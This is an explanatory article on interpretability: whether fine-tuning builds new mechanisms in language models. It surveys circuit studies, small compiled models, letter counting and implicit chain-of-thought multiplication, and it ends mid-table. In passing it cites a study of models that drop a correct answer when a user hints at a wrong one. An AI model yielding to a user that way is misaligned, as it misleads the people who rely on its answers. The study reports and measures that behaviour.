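# Cases where fine-tuning constructs mechanisms absent from the pretrained model

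## What a mechanism is and how to tell that a model lacked it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers of most language models in public use first train a network to predict ordinary text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples until it follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or refuses certain requests. Researchers who compare models before and after fine-tuning mostly find the same internal mechanisms in both, strengthened, weakened or put to a different use. In some cases, however, fine-tuning seems to have produced mechanisms that the earlier model did not have. Identifying these cases requires a definition of "mechanism" and a standard of evidence for showing that a model lacked one, which is harder to set.

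### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and its layers update that vector one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The components in each layer do all the processing, reading from the stream and adding their results back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added.

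The components are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head moves information from one token to another. At token $i$ it adds

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, the matrix $W_V$ selects what to copy, $W_O$ sets where in the stream the copy lands, and the weights $A_{ij}$ fix how strongly token $i$ draws on each token up to and including itself. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward block that follows attention) works on one token at a time. It passes the vector through a large bank of simple nonlinear units, called neurons, and adds the output to the stream.

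Components in a transformer communicate through a shared residual stream. A later component picks up what an earlier one wrote only if its input weights respond to the directions in which the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues express this as a product of matrices, the input weights of the later layer times the output weights of the earlier one. If the product is close to zero, the two have no effect on each other. "Wiring" in a transformer means this match between outputs and inputs, together with the attention patterns that carry information to the token where it is used.

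Pretraining starts from random weights and changes them over many steps to make the next token in a huge collection of text more probable. Each step has the form $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, which moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient of the error $L$, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting how far. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights, usually with a small learning rate and far fewer steps, so the weights tend to end near where they began. Low-rank adaptation, described in *LoRA* (2021), restricts the change further by freezing an old weight matrix $W_0$ and training only a small addition. The layer then computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices and $B$ starts at zero. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Small steps and thin matrices both favour adjusting existing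 mechanisms over building new ones, which is one reason to expect reuse before looking at any data.

### Circuits, patching and probes

A mechanism is the internal computation by which a model produces a behaviour. Two models can give the same answers by different mechanisms, and a model can contain most of a mechanism and still give wrong answers. Researchers usually describe a mechanism by its circuit, which is the subset of components, and the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour.

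The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that call for different answers, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer shifts. A large shift means the component has a causal role. A weaker tool is the linear probe, a linear model trained to read some quantity, such as a partial sum, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but the network may not use it. Patching can determine whether it does.

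### The reuse picture: entity tracking

The standard example of reuse comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, using a task in which the model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on for seven boxes, and must then complete "Box F contains the". They compared the pretrained model LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna, fine-tuned on user conversations; Goat, fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat, fine-tuned on the same arithmetic with all weights free to change. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, even though the arithmetic data was unrelated to boxes.

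Using patching, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original LLaMA-7B, divided into four groups. One group gathers information at the earlier mention of the box's label. Another picks up the correct object's position in the passage at the label in the question. A third carries that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to attend to the object and copy its name into the output. To test whether the circuit survived fine-tuning, the researchers kept these 72 heads, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and measured accuracy again. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy as a share of the whole model's.

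| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The groups also kept their roles in every version of the model. In a further test, Prakash and colleagues took the outputs of the name-copying heads in Goat and FLoat and inserted them unchanged into the original LLaMA-7B, which raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models.

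Arithmetic training added 16 points of accuracy, but the table shows only 6 or 7 of them when the original 72 heads are tested on their own, a gap that summaries of this result tend to omit. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, roughly the original set plus about a hundred more. The extra heads do the same jobs as the old ones, so the computation is the same and "reuse" is a fair word for it. But counting heads can't distinguish reuse from construction, because the number of heads more than doubled even in this case, which people cite as evidence that fine-tuning adds nothing.

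### Reuse after other kinds of training

The work on entity tracking covered only one task in one family of models. Two studies from 2026 tested the same idea on tasks where a model must choose between a statement in the prompt and a fact it learned in pretraining.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion weights with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. A prompt might state that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then ask for his sport. The pretrained models accepted the false statement in 65% to 87% of cases, and the tuned ones in 22% to 37%. Despite this change in behaviour, the most important attention heads were mostly the same before and after tuning. The overlap between the sets of top heads (shared members divided by all members of either set) was 0.60 to 0.82. Switching off the five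 heads that most promote the prompt's answer made the pretrained Gemma model give that answer 83 percentage points less often, while switching off random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained one starting model in nine ways, using supervised fine-tuning (imitating written answers), direct preference optimisation or DPO (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and a form of reinforcement learning (rewarding the model's own good answers). DPO had the largest effect, raising one measure of following the prompt from 0.59 to 0.96. In the recipes they examined, seven or eight of the eight most important heads were the same as before training. Before this training, they had also estimated a direction in the residual stream that separates following the prompt from following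 memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model removed most of its gain, and adding it to the starting model recovered 35% of that gain without further training. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the result does not show whether the mechanism was present in the raw pretrained model.

Overlap between heads is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and found that circuits made of heads and MLP layers overlap heavily even for unrelated tasks. With one of their two methods, disabling a task's own circuit hurt accuracy only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. If any two tasks share most of their components, overlap between the same task's circuits before and after training shows little. Gupta and Gupta controlled for this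 by running the same procedure on a plain recall task. Recall shared none of the conflict task's eight heads, and disabling those heads severely damaged performance on the conflict task but barely affected recall. The entity tracking work used random circuits as a baseline but had no comparable control task.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They followed circuits step by step through supervised fine-tuning of two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They report that the circuits moved a lot, much more in attention than in MLP layers, even on a task where the model started above 85% accuracy. Part of the disagreement may come from their measure, which adds up every change in the causal strength of every connection, so a circuit that keeps all its parts and merely doubles in strength counts as having moved. But they also report that other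 components replaced critical ones, which a change in strength alone would not explain.

### Three degrees of absence

Saying that a model lacked a mechanism can mean that it lacked the behaviour, the connections between components, or the components themselves. To separate these, suppose a model answers 7 × 6, 4 × 6 and 240 + 42 correctly but gets 47 × 6 wrong. Some of its MLP layers write digit products into the residual stream, and other components add numbers, but only numbers that appear as tokens in the prompt. The products are either in directions that the adder's input weights don't pick up, or at a token position from which no attention head copies them.

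This model can multiply and add, but its adder does not use the multiplier's output. A probe would find the 42 in the model's activations, but patching in a different product would not change the final answer, because nothing downstream depends on it. If a training run then aligns the adder's inputs with the multiplier's outputs, it has constructed a mechanism that the model lacked, even though the model could already do both operations.

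In a second version of the story, the wiring is in place, but the model follows "47 × 6 =" with another exercise, as a page from a workbook might. Only the behaviour is missing, and two solved examples in the prompt could bring it out. A model with a wrapper, a thin learned change over an intact capability, would be in much the same state. In a third version, the model lacks a component that computes digit products, so training has to make one.

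The line between wiring and parts is less firm than this suggests, because information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If the digit products appear in layer 20 and the adder sits in layer 12, no adjustment of inputs and outputs can feed the products to the adder. Training would have to build a second adder after layer 20 or a second multiplier before layer 12, so a model that has all the parts can still lack one at the layer where it is needed.

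Existing studies are also least decisive about wiring. Pandere and colleagues measured connections as well as heads and found lower overlap for connections, between 0.39 and 0.61. For the Qwen model, the figure was 0.67 among the ten strongest connections and 0.35 among the top thousand. Their decision rule, fixed in advance, classifies a model as "gated" or "rewired" by its heads alone, so a model whose old heads had entirely new connections would still be classified as gated. The rule is reasonable for testing whether tools built for one model carry over to the other, but it cannot detect construction by wiring. Missing wiring can hold back a whole ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ties the abrupt appearance of abilities during pretraining, in small Pythia models, to the moment when a model learns one core attention pattern.

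### The argument from failure

Claims that fine-tuning built something new nearly always rest on an argument of this shape:

1. The base model (the model before fine-tuning) fails at the task.
2. If it had the mechanism, some prompt, some probe or some brief training would reveal it.
3. No prompt, probe or brief training does.
4. So the mechanism was absent.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows from the second and third lines without the failure. The failure matters mainly because a success would have ended the search at once.

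Even so, people often treat a failure as enough to show that a mechanism is absent, though failures have many causes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on attributing mental capacities to language models, argues that a failure supports absence only when no equally good explanation is compatible with the capacity being there. The usual rival explanation is the format of the test. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that drop a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. In the chat format of an assistant, four of six base models could hardly answer the questions, so they had few correct answers to drop, and fine-tuning seemed to have added the weakness in four models. In plain text, which both the base and fine-tuned versions can handle, the increase vanished or reversed in three of those four. Reading a model's probabilities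 directly avoids some of this trouble. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues that the probabilities a model assigns to strings are better evidence of its competence than its replies to questions.

The conditional in line 2 can be challenged from both sides. A mechanism might exist but stay hidden from every test anyone would think to run. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives nearly every string some probability above zero, so "the model can never produce this" is almost always false when taken literally. What a model can reach in practice depends on how one samples from it, how one scores the output and how much compute one uses. They therefore define the creation of a capability as a change in what is reachable under a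 finite budget. This definition is sensible for behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether a mechanism exists, because a correct answer that turns up once in ten thousand samples may come from a weak mechanism or a lucky guess.

The tests may also appear to reveal a mechanism that the model never had, because brief training can build mechanisms as well as uncover them. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes networks with random, frozen internal weights that learn arithmetic tasks when training changes only their embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors and back. These networks had no pretraining, so there was no learned mechanism to uncover. Prompts can mislead in the same way. If a prompt gets the imaginary multiplier to write down "42" before answering, the product becomes a token, which the adder can read. The model then succeeds, even though it still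 has no internal route from product to sum.

Line 3 is only as reliable as the search behind it. In Gupta and colleagues' study, anyone who tried only bare chat prompts would have reported that the base model didn't have the weakness. Putting eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised the rate of the weakness from 22% to 69% on one set of items. About 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, brought it to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Circuit analysis can also miss mechanisms. Li and Subramani ran two standard methods on the same tasks and got circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks. Failing to find a circuit with one method is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and even models that fail the task can have circuits that faithfully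 reproduce their computation.

Even if the argument holds, it does not show whether the model lacked components or the connections between them. Determining that requires examining the model's internals.

### Checks that strengthen the conclusion

The easiest check is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt. It changes no weights, so any ability that appears was already available to the model. If the model succeeds without writing out intermediate steps, that is strong evidence that it already had the mechanism, while failure is only weak evidence that it lacked it.

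Probes can give evidence about which parts exist, provided they come with controls. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and compare the scores. When Gupta and Gupta did this for their direction, the probe scored 0.818, where 0.5 is chance, and beat the arbitrary-label control by 0.339. A second control runs the analysis on a network with random weights to check that the result depends on training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that automatic scores for how interpretable a network's internal features are separated trained from random networks at small sizes, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. For the imaginary multiplier, suppose a probe found the product both before and after fine-tuning, but patching the product changed the answer only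 after. That would suggest that the model already represented the product and that fine-tuning made the answer depend on it.

A from-scratch control is a model with the same architecture, trained on the same task from random weights. If it does as well as the fine-tuned model, pretraining contributed nothing that the task needed. If it fails where the fine-tuned model succeeds, something carried over from pretraining, although the control does not show what.

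Speed of learning refines that comparison. The idea is that a model which already has a mechanism should need few examples to start using it, and a model which lacks it should need many. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a quantity. Take the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, subtract the loss $L_{\text{test}}$ that the finished model has on new examples, and add up the differences:

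$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$ under the weights at that point in training, and $\theta^*$ denotes the final weights. The sum measures, in bits or a similar unit, how much usable information the weights gained from the data. If the right rule is already among a few candidates in the model, one or two examples can be enough to identify it. If the task consists of many separate pieces, the gain per example can rise during training until the data have covered all the pieces. These patterns come from toy models. A model that is only learning how to phrase its answers also produces an early burst of apparent learning, so one should score only the answer itself.

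A more basic problem with judging by speed is that slow learning does not show that useful parts were missing, since they may have been present in a form that training could not easily pick up. In a small experiment, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took networks that had mastered addition in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap round, as on a clock) and retrained them on subtraction, which uses the same internal features in a different combination. A network with a concentrated addition circuit needed 640 passes through the data. One with the circuit spread out could add just as well but needed 1,540 passes, no better than starting from random weights. On another target, every network that had learned addition took 1,800 passes or more, against 1,200 from scratch.

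Fast learning during fine-tuning does not show that the pretrained model already had the mechanism. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a simple kind of network, that fine-tuning can add a feature that pretraining never touched while leaving the old features intact. Fine-tuning is also faster than learning the whole model from scratch, because the number of examples it needs grows only with the size of the input, while the number needed from scratch also grows with the number of features.

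## When fine-tuning adds a program to a small model

Nobody has a full list of the mechanisms inside a large language model, so any claim that one was missing depends on having searched for it. With a small model, the experimenter can decide beforehand what it will be able to do. Jain, Kirk and colleagues did this with networks that count letters in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities, but their tables include settings where the model could do the task only after fine-tuning.

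### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues split each input $x$ into an identifier, which states the task, and the data $x_d$ to work on. Let $f_C$ be the function that gives the right answer for task $C$. A model $M$ with $L$ layers has the capability $C$ on a set of inputs $X_C$ if

$$\text{for every } x \in X_C \text{ there is a layer } l \le L \text{ with } \mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)$$

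where $\mathrm{Read}_l$ is a linear readout of layer $l$. A model can count a's, then, if a linear probe somewhere in it gives the right number for every string in the stated set. The set matters because an 8-bit adder, for example, can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

Having a capability in this sense is weaker than having a working mechanism: the unused 42 in the multiplier example would pass.

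A wrapper is a small function $g$ that fine-tuning adds on top of an old capability $f_C$, so that the model computes $g(f_C(x_d))$. Suppose a model can count a's and is fine-tuned to count b's in strings that always contain exactly one more b than a. It can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. "Add one" is the wrapper, and it gives the wrong answer on strings without exactly one more b than a.

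### Two kinds of small model

The first kind of model had no training before fine-tuning. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Operations on single tokens become MLP layers, operations that gather information from other tokens become attention heads, and each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. Jain and colleagues compiled a program that marks every *a* in a string and outputs the number of marks. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b*'s.

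This network's program is known, so it is certain that the network does not count b's. But the steps after the marking would work for any letter, so in principle fine-tuning only has to change which letter the network marks.

The second kind were transformers with about 3 million weights, which Jain and colleagues trained from random weights on strings from a generated grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random until only letters remain. Each string began with tokens for the task and the letter. After "count" and "a", for example, the model had to output how often "a" occurred in the last 40 positions. Pretraining also included four other tasks, while fine-tuning used only one task, such as counting b's.

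The researchers varied three things. In pretraining, the counting questions were about b with probability 0.3, 0.1 or 0.001. The main text describes the fine-tuning learning rates as a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, while the appendix lists them as $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ and also reports runs at $10^{-4}$. The shortcut, one more b than a, held in none, 50%, 80% or all of the fine-tuning strings.

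### Learning to count a new letter

After 200,000 steps of pretraining, the models trained with b in 10% or 30% of counting questions counted b's with 99.9% accuracy. The model trained with b in 0.1% of them scored 27.1%. Fine-tuning this model for 10,000 steps gave the following accuracy on strings without the shortcut.

| Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Higher rate ($10^{-5}$) | Lower rate ($10^{-6}$) |
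|---|---|---|
| none | 99.8% | 51.8% |
| 50% | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 8.9% |
| all | 0% | 0% |

At the higher rate, and with at least some strings that broke the shortcut, the model gained a counting ability it had lacked. Jain and colleagues also say that it learned this ability during fine-tuning. The pattern recurs on a second task, giving the position of a letter's sixth occurrence, where accuracy rose from 9.3% to 85.4% at the higher rate but only to 23.3% at the lower one.

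The rarity of b in pretraining matters only insofar as it affects what the model learns. After 50,000 pretraining steps instead of 200,000, the model pretrained with b in 10% of questions still counted b's correctly only 15.8% of the time. Fine-tuning without the shortcut raised its accuracy to 99.8% at the higher learning rate and 56.8% at the lower one, similar to the results for the model pretrained with b in very few questions.

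The lower learning rate, $10^{-6}$, may have failed to produce the new count only because the weights had not moved far enough when training stopped. The main model's accuracy at that rate was still climbing, from 28.5% after 1,000 steps to 51.8% after 10,000. Cutting the rate tenfold also seems to have much the same effect as cutting the number of steps tenfold. At $10^{-5}$, the model reached 39.8% after 1,000 steps, not far from its accuracy after 10,000 steps at $10^{-6}$. At $10^{-4}$, it reached 99.4% in 1,000 steps. A run of 100,000 steps at the lower rate would test this explanation, but every run stopped at 10,000.

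The result in the bottom row of the table is not specific to construction either. When every fine-tuning string contained the shortcut, even the models that could already count b's fell from 99.9% to 3.6% and 19.6% at the higher rate. Training on such data does not penalise counting the a's and adding one. The prior skill did help when only 80% of the strings contained the shortcut. At the lower rate, the models that could already count b's then stayed above 99%, while the model without the skill scored 8.9%.

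At the higher rate and without any shortcut, the model pretrained on hardly any b's learned to count them, but its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 10.2%. The models that could already count both letters still scored 85.3% and 97.5% on a's. In probes, the count of a's also became harder to read only in the first model, and only at the higher rate. Fine-tuning may therefore have turned an a-counter into a b-counter, in which case the only new part would be whatever picks out the b's. I would still call this a modest case of construction. Patching could show how much of the old counter survives in the new one.

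The compiled network's attention patterns show the change. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, attention stayed on the a's and the network counted b's correctly 27.2% of the time. At $10^{-2}$, with no shortcut in the data, it also attended to the b's and scored 98.8%. With the shortcut in every string, attention stayed on the a's and the network scored 0.2% when tested without it. Attention to the b's weakened gradually as the shortcut became more common. Accuracy was still 97.0% with the shortcut in 80% of strings, but fell to 39.3% at 90%.

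A higher learning rate does not always give higher accuracy. For example, another compiled program sorts the letters of a string and outputs the letter at a fixed position in the sorted order. Fine-tuning changed the target to a different position. The lowest rate, $10^{-4}$, left the sorting intact, changed only the step that selects the letter, and reached 91.1% accuracy. Rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ damaged the sorting and reached 28.5% and 52.6%. A rate of $10^{-1}$ also damaged the sorting but reached 99.3%, so the network had presumably learned another way to do the task.

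### Removing a wrapper

If fine-tuning has only added a wrapper, removing the wrapper should restore the old skill. Jain and colleagues deleted the neurons whose removal would most reduce the error on counting a's. In models that had little training on b before being fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's but lowered accuracy on the new task. In the compiled network, deleting one weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points, but only after fine-tuning on data with the shortcut.

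The deletions probably uncovered an existing skill. Choosing neurons by their effect on the old task is a mild form of training, which could have built the skill, but in the compiled network the same procedure did not produce the gain when the fine-tuning data had no shortcut.

In their other test, reverse fine-tuning, they train the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measure how fast the skill returns. Models with prior exposure to both letters recovered the ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. The model with very little prior exposure to b took about 3,000. A model pretrained to count b's and then taught to count a's needed 4,500 steps, and learned only at the higher learning rate. The gap is real but not large, so recovery speed alone is weak evidence that the model with little exposure to b had kept its original ability to count a's.

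In a further experiment, the counting task had three interchangeable names. Fine-tuning under one name made the model fail at counting a's under that name, but it still counted them perfectly under the other two if b had appeared often enough in pretraining.

### Learning to write plot twists

Jain and colleagues also trained language models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories labelled for features such as dialogue or a plot twist. The control model's pretraining data included no stories labelled as having a twist. The researchers then fine-tuned it only on stories with twists. They did the same with models that had learned to write twists and had then been trained not to, either by fine-tuning on stories without twists or by also attaching the "twist" label to stories that had none.

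| Model | Stories with a twist at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Trained out with false labels, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained out with false labels, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Trained out by filtering, higher rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Trained out by filtering, lower rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |

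The models trained with false labels are the best comparison because they started at the same 12% as the control. They relearned faster, as one would expect if they still had the skill, but the control, which had never seen a labelled twist, eventually learned to write twists equally well.

These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each came from about 16 stories, and a model whose skill had been trained out by a third method went from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300. A classifier with 92% accuracy decided which stories had twists, so the 12% at the start may be mostly classification errors. The loss on stories with twists is steadier evidence. It fell quickly in the models that had once had the skill, and the control's loss never got as low.

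The control could already write coherent stories, so it may also have needed to learn little more than to put a surprise in the middle. In the example story that the researchers print, the twist is a sudden wind that blows an engine off its tracks. Nobody has traced the circuit, and this case shows a new behaviour more clearly than a new mechanism.

### How far the toy results carry

Experiments on small models show that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a computation the model lacked, but they can't show how often this happens. The researchers' "rarely" describes conditions they chose. For large models, it rests on their stated assumption that a model pretrained on a huge corpus is unlikely to lack every capability relevant to a new task. That assumption is plausible for most instruction tuning, but it is disputed in the candidate cases of construction.

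Compiled networks are also odd to train. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero. Each feature also has its own directions, whereas features in trained networks often share them. Jain and colleagues had to add a little random noise to the weights to keep training stable. Lindner and colleagues advise treating results on compiled models as a minimum bar for a method. When they used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting program into fewer dimensions, the result sorted numbers almost perfectly but stored each number's target position in a different form. Knowing the original program is therefore not enough to determine how the network works after training. The grammar-trained models avoid this problem because they learned their skills by gradient descent, but they can do little beyond five tasks.

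Recent work on language models partly fits the wrapper picture. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical data sharply reduced its accuracy in mathematics, and describes a way to recover such losses without retraining. But the method uses the original weights, so it could be putting the skill back instead of uncovering it. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes small side networks that attach to a frozen fine-tuned model and correct its activations. They brought general test scores to 93.4% of the base models' average while keeping 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score in their specialist domains. This is consistent with fine-tuning having masked the general skills, but a side network adds its own weights and might supply part of what was lost.

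In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) ran the closest test of whether fine-tuning can construct a new mechanism in a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on three tasks, with a penalty for drifting from its original predictions on ordinary text. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 99.8% at counting the x's in a string of x's and y's, and from 0.0% to 100% at judging whether brackets balance. The 0.0% scores are little evidence of what GPT-2 lacked. Judging brackets is a yes-or-no question, on which guessing should score about half, so the model was almost certainly failing to answer in the expected form before fine-tuning.

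The counting score fell on unfamiliar strings, to 3.5% when they were three times as long and to 3.0% when the y's became z's. Vergara-Browne and Soto also trained the model's residual stream to match the variables of a compiled program. Adding noise to those variables hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model did use them. This training helped with brackets, where the model scored 98.5% on the longer strings, against 88.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. It did not help with counting, where the model scored 2.8% on longer strings and 4.6% with z's in place of y's. In both versions, fine-tuning had added something that counted x's among y's at familiar lengths, which is much less general than the counting program.

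## Learning multi-digit multiplication without written steps

Multiplying two long numbers takes a longer program than counting letters or checking brackets, with dozens of operations that depend on one another. Language models usually do it by writing down the intermediate results first, a practice known as chain of thought. However, GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million weights, can learn through an indirect kind of fine-tuning to multiply nine-digit numbers and output only the answer. When researchers train it directly on problems and answers, it scores zero. This makes multiplication one of the better candidates for a mechanism that fine-tuning constructed, although the evidence about what GPT-2 already had is weaker than it first appears.

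### Columns and carries

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, adds up the products in each column and carries. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, put this into formulas. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 8331 has $a_0=1$, $a_1=3$, $a_2=3$ and $a_3=8$. Column $k$ collects the products whose positions add up to $k$:

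$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

Adding the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column to the right gives the running value $\hat{c}_k$, which determines both the answer digit $c_k$ and the next carry:

$$\hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

For 8331 × 5015, the columns come out as follows.

| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
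|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 1×1, 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1×0, 3×1, 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 1×5, 3×0, 3×1, 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5, 3×0, 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×5, 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten millions | – | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

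In the thousands column, the products 5, 0, 3 and 40 sum to 48. Adding the carry of 1 gives 49, so the digit is 9 and the new carry is 4. Reading the digits from the bottom row up gives 41779965.

A model that outputs only the answer has one pass through its layers for each digit. To produce the 9 in the thousands column, it has to multiply four pairs of digits from different places in the prompt, add the products, and include a carry that depends on six more products in the lower columns. The digits it has already written help only partly, because they record the remainder but not the carry. A 9 could come from a running value of 9, 19, 29, 39 or 49, and only 49 gives the right carry for the next column. Written steps remove the problem because the model can read the carry from the text in later passes.

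Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependency, because a digit in the middle of the answer depends on digits across the whole input. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that the distance comes from writing the numbers as a string and processing them with a fixed number of layers. Wei arranged the products of every pair of digits from two binary numbers on a grid, where aligning and carrying involve only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned one local rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and applying that rule repeatedly gave the correct product for every tested pair of 4,096-bit numbers.

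The grid supplies all the products in advance, though, while a language model must compute them from a string in a fixed number of layers. Wei's result still narrows down what the model must learn. Single-digit products and carries are simple, and the hard part is bringing the right digits together within those layers.

### Removing the steps token by token

Implicit chain of thought means training with written steps and then answering without them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, in which a teacher model wrote out its steps and a second network learned to predict the teacher's internal states. This method raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit products from 2% to 96%.

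A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that works better. They first fine-tune a model to write out the whole calculation. For 8331 × 5015, this means the partial products 41655, 83310, 0 and 41655000, with all numbers written backwards so that the units come first. They then keep training while deleting the steps from the examples, a few tokens at a time from the front, until only the problem and the answer remain.

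If $x$ is the problem, $y$ the answer and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the tokens of the written steps, the loss at training step $t$ is

$$L_t = -\log P_\theta\big(y,\; z_{1+\min(s(t),m)},\dots,z_m \mid x\big), \qquad s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps in one pass through the data and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens to delete per pass. Deng and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 8. Four-digit products have 46 step tokens, which are gone after about six passes. Nine-digit products have 246 and need about 31 passes. With 808,000 problems in the training set, the model works through some 25 million examples before the last step token disappears.

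At the start of this schedule, GPT-2 is much like the imaginary multiplier that could add 42 only after writing it down. Removing a step token makes the answer worse unless the network produces the same information internally, and gradient descent reinforces any change that helps it do so. Each stage moves only a small part of the calculation inside the network.

Each deletion also disturbs the training, and the method has two devices to deal with this. The first concerns the optimiser, AdamW, which scales every weight's step by a running average of that weight's squared gradients. A deletion changes the loss abruptly and makes the averages misleading, so Deng and colleagues reset them each time. The second device, removal smoothing, deletes $s(t)+o$ tokens instead of $s(t)$, where $o$ is a random number with

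$$P(o) \propto e^{-\lambda o}, \qquad o = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

With $\lambda = 4$, $o$ is zero in 98% of cases. In the other 2%, the model gets at least one token fewer than the schedule calls for, which gives it some practice at the next stage before that stage begins.

Both smoothing and the resets were necessary on seven-digit products. Without smoothing, accuracy fell to zero after about 50 deletions and did not recover. Without the resets, it collapsed at around 100. Deleting 16 tokens per pass, or deleting from the end of the steps instead of the beginning, also failed. Even with the full method, accuracy dropped to zero at one point before recovering. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, and only one learned the task.

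The share of answers that GPT-2 Small got entirely right is below.

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps written out | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
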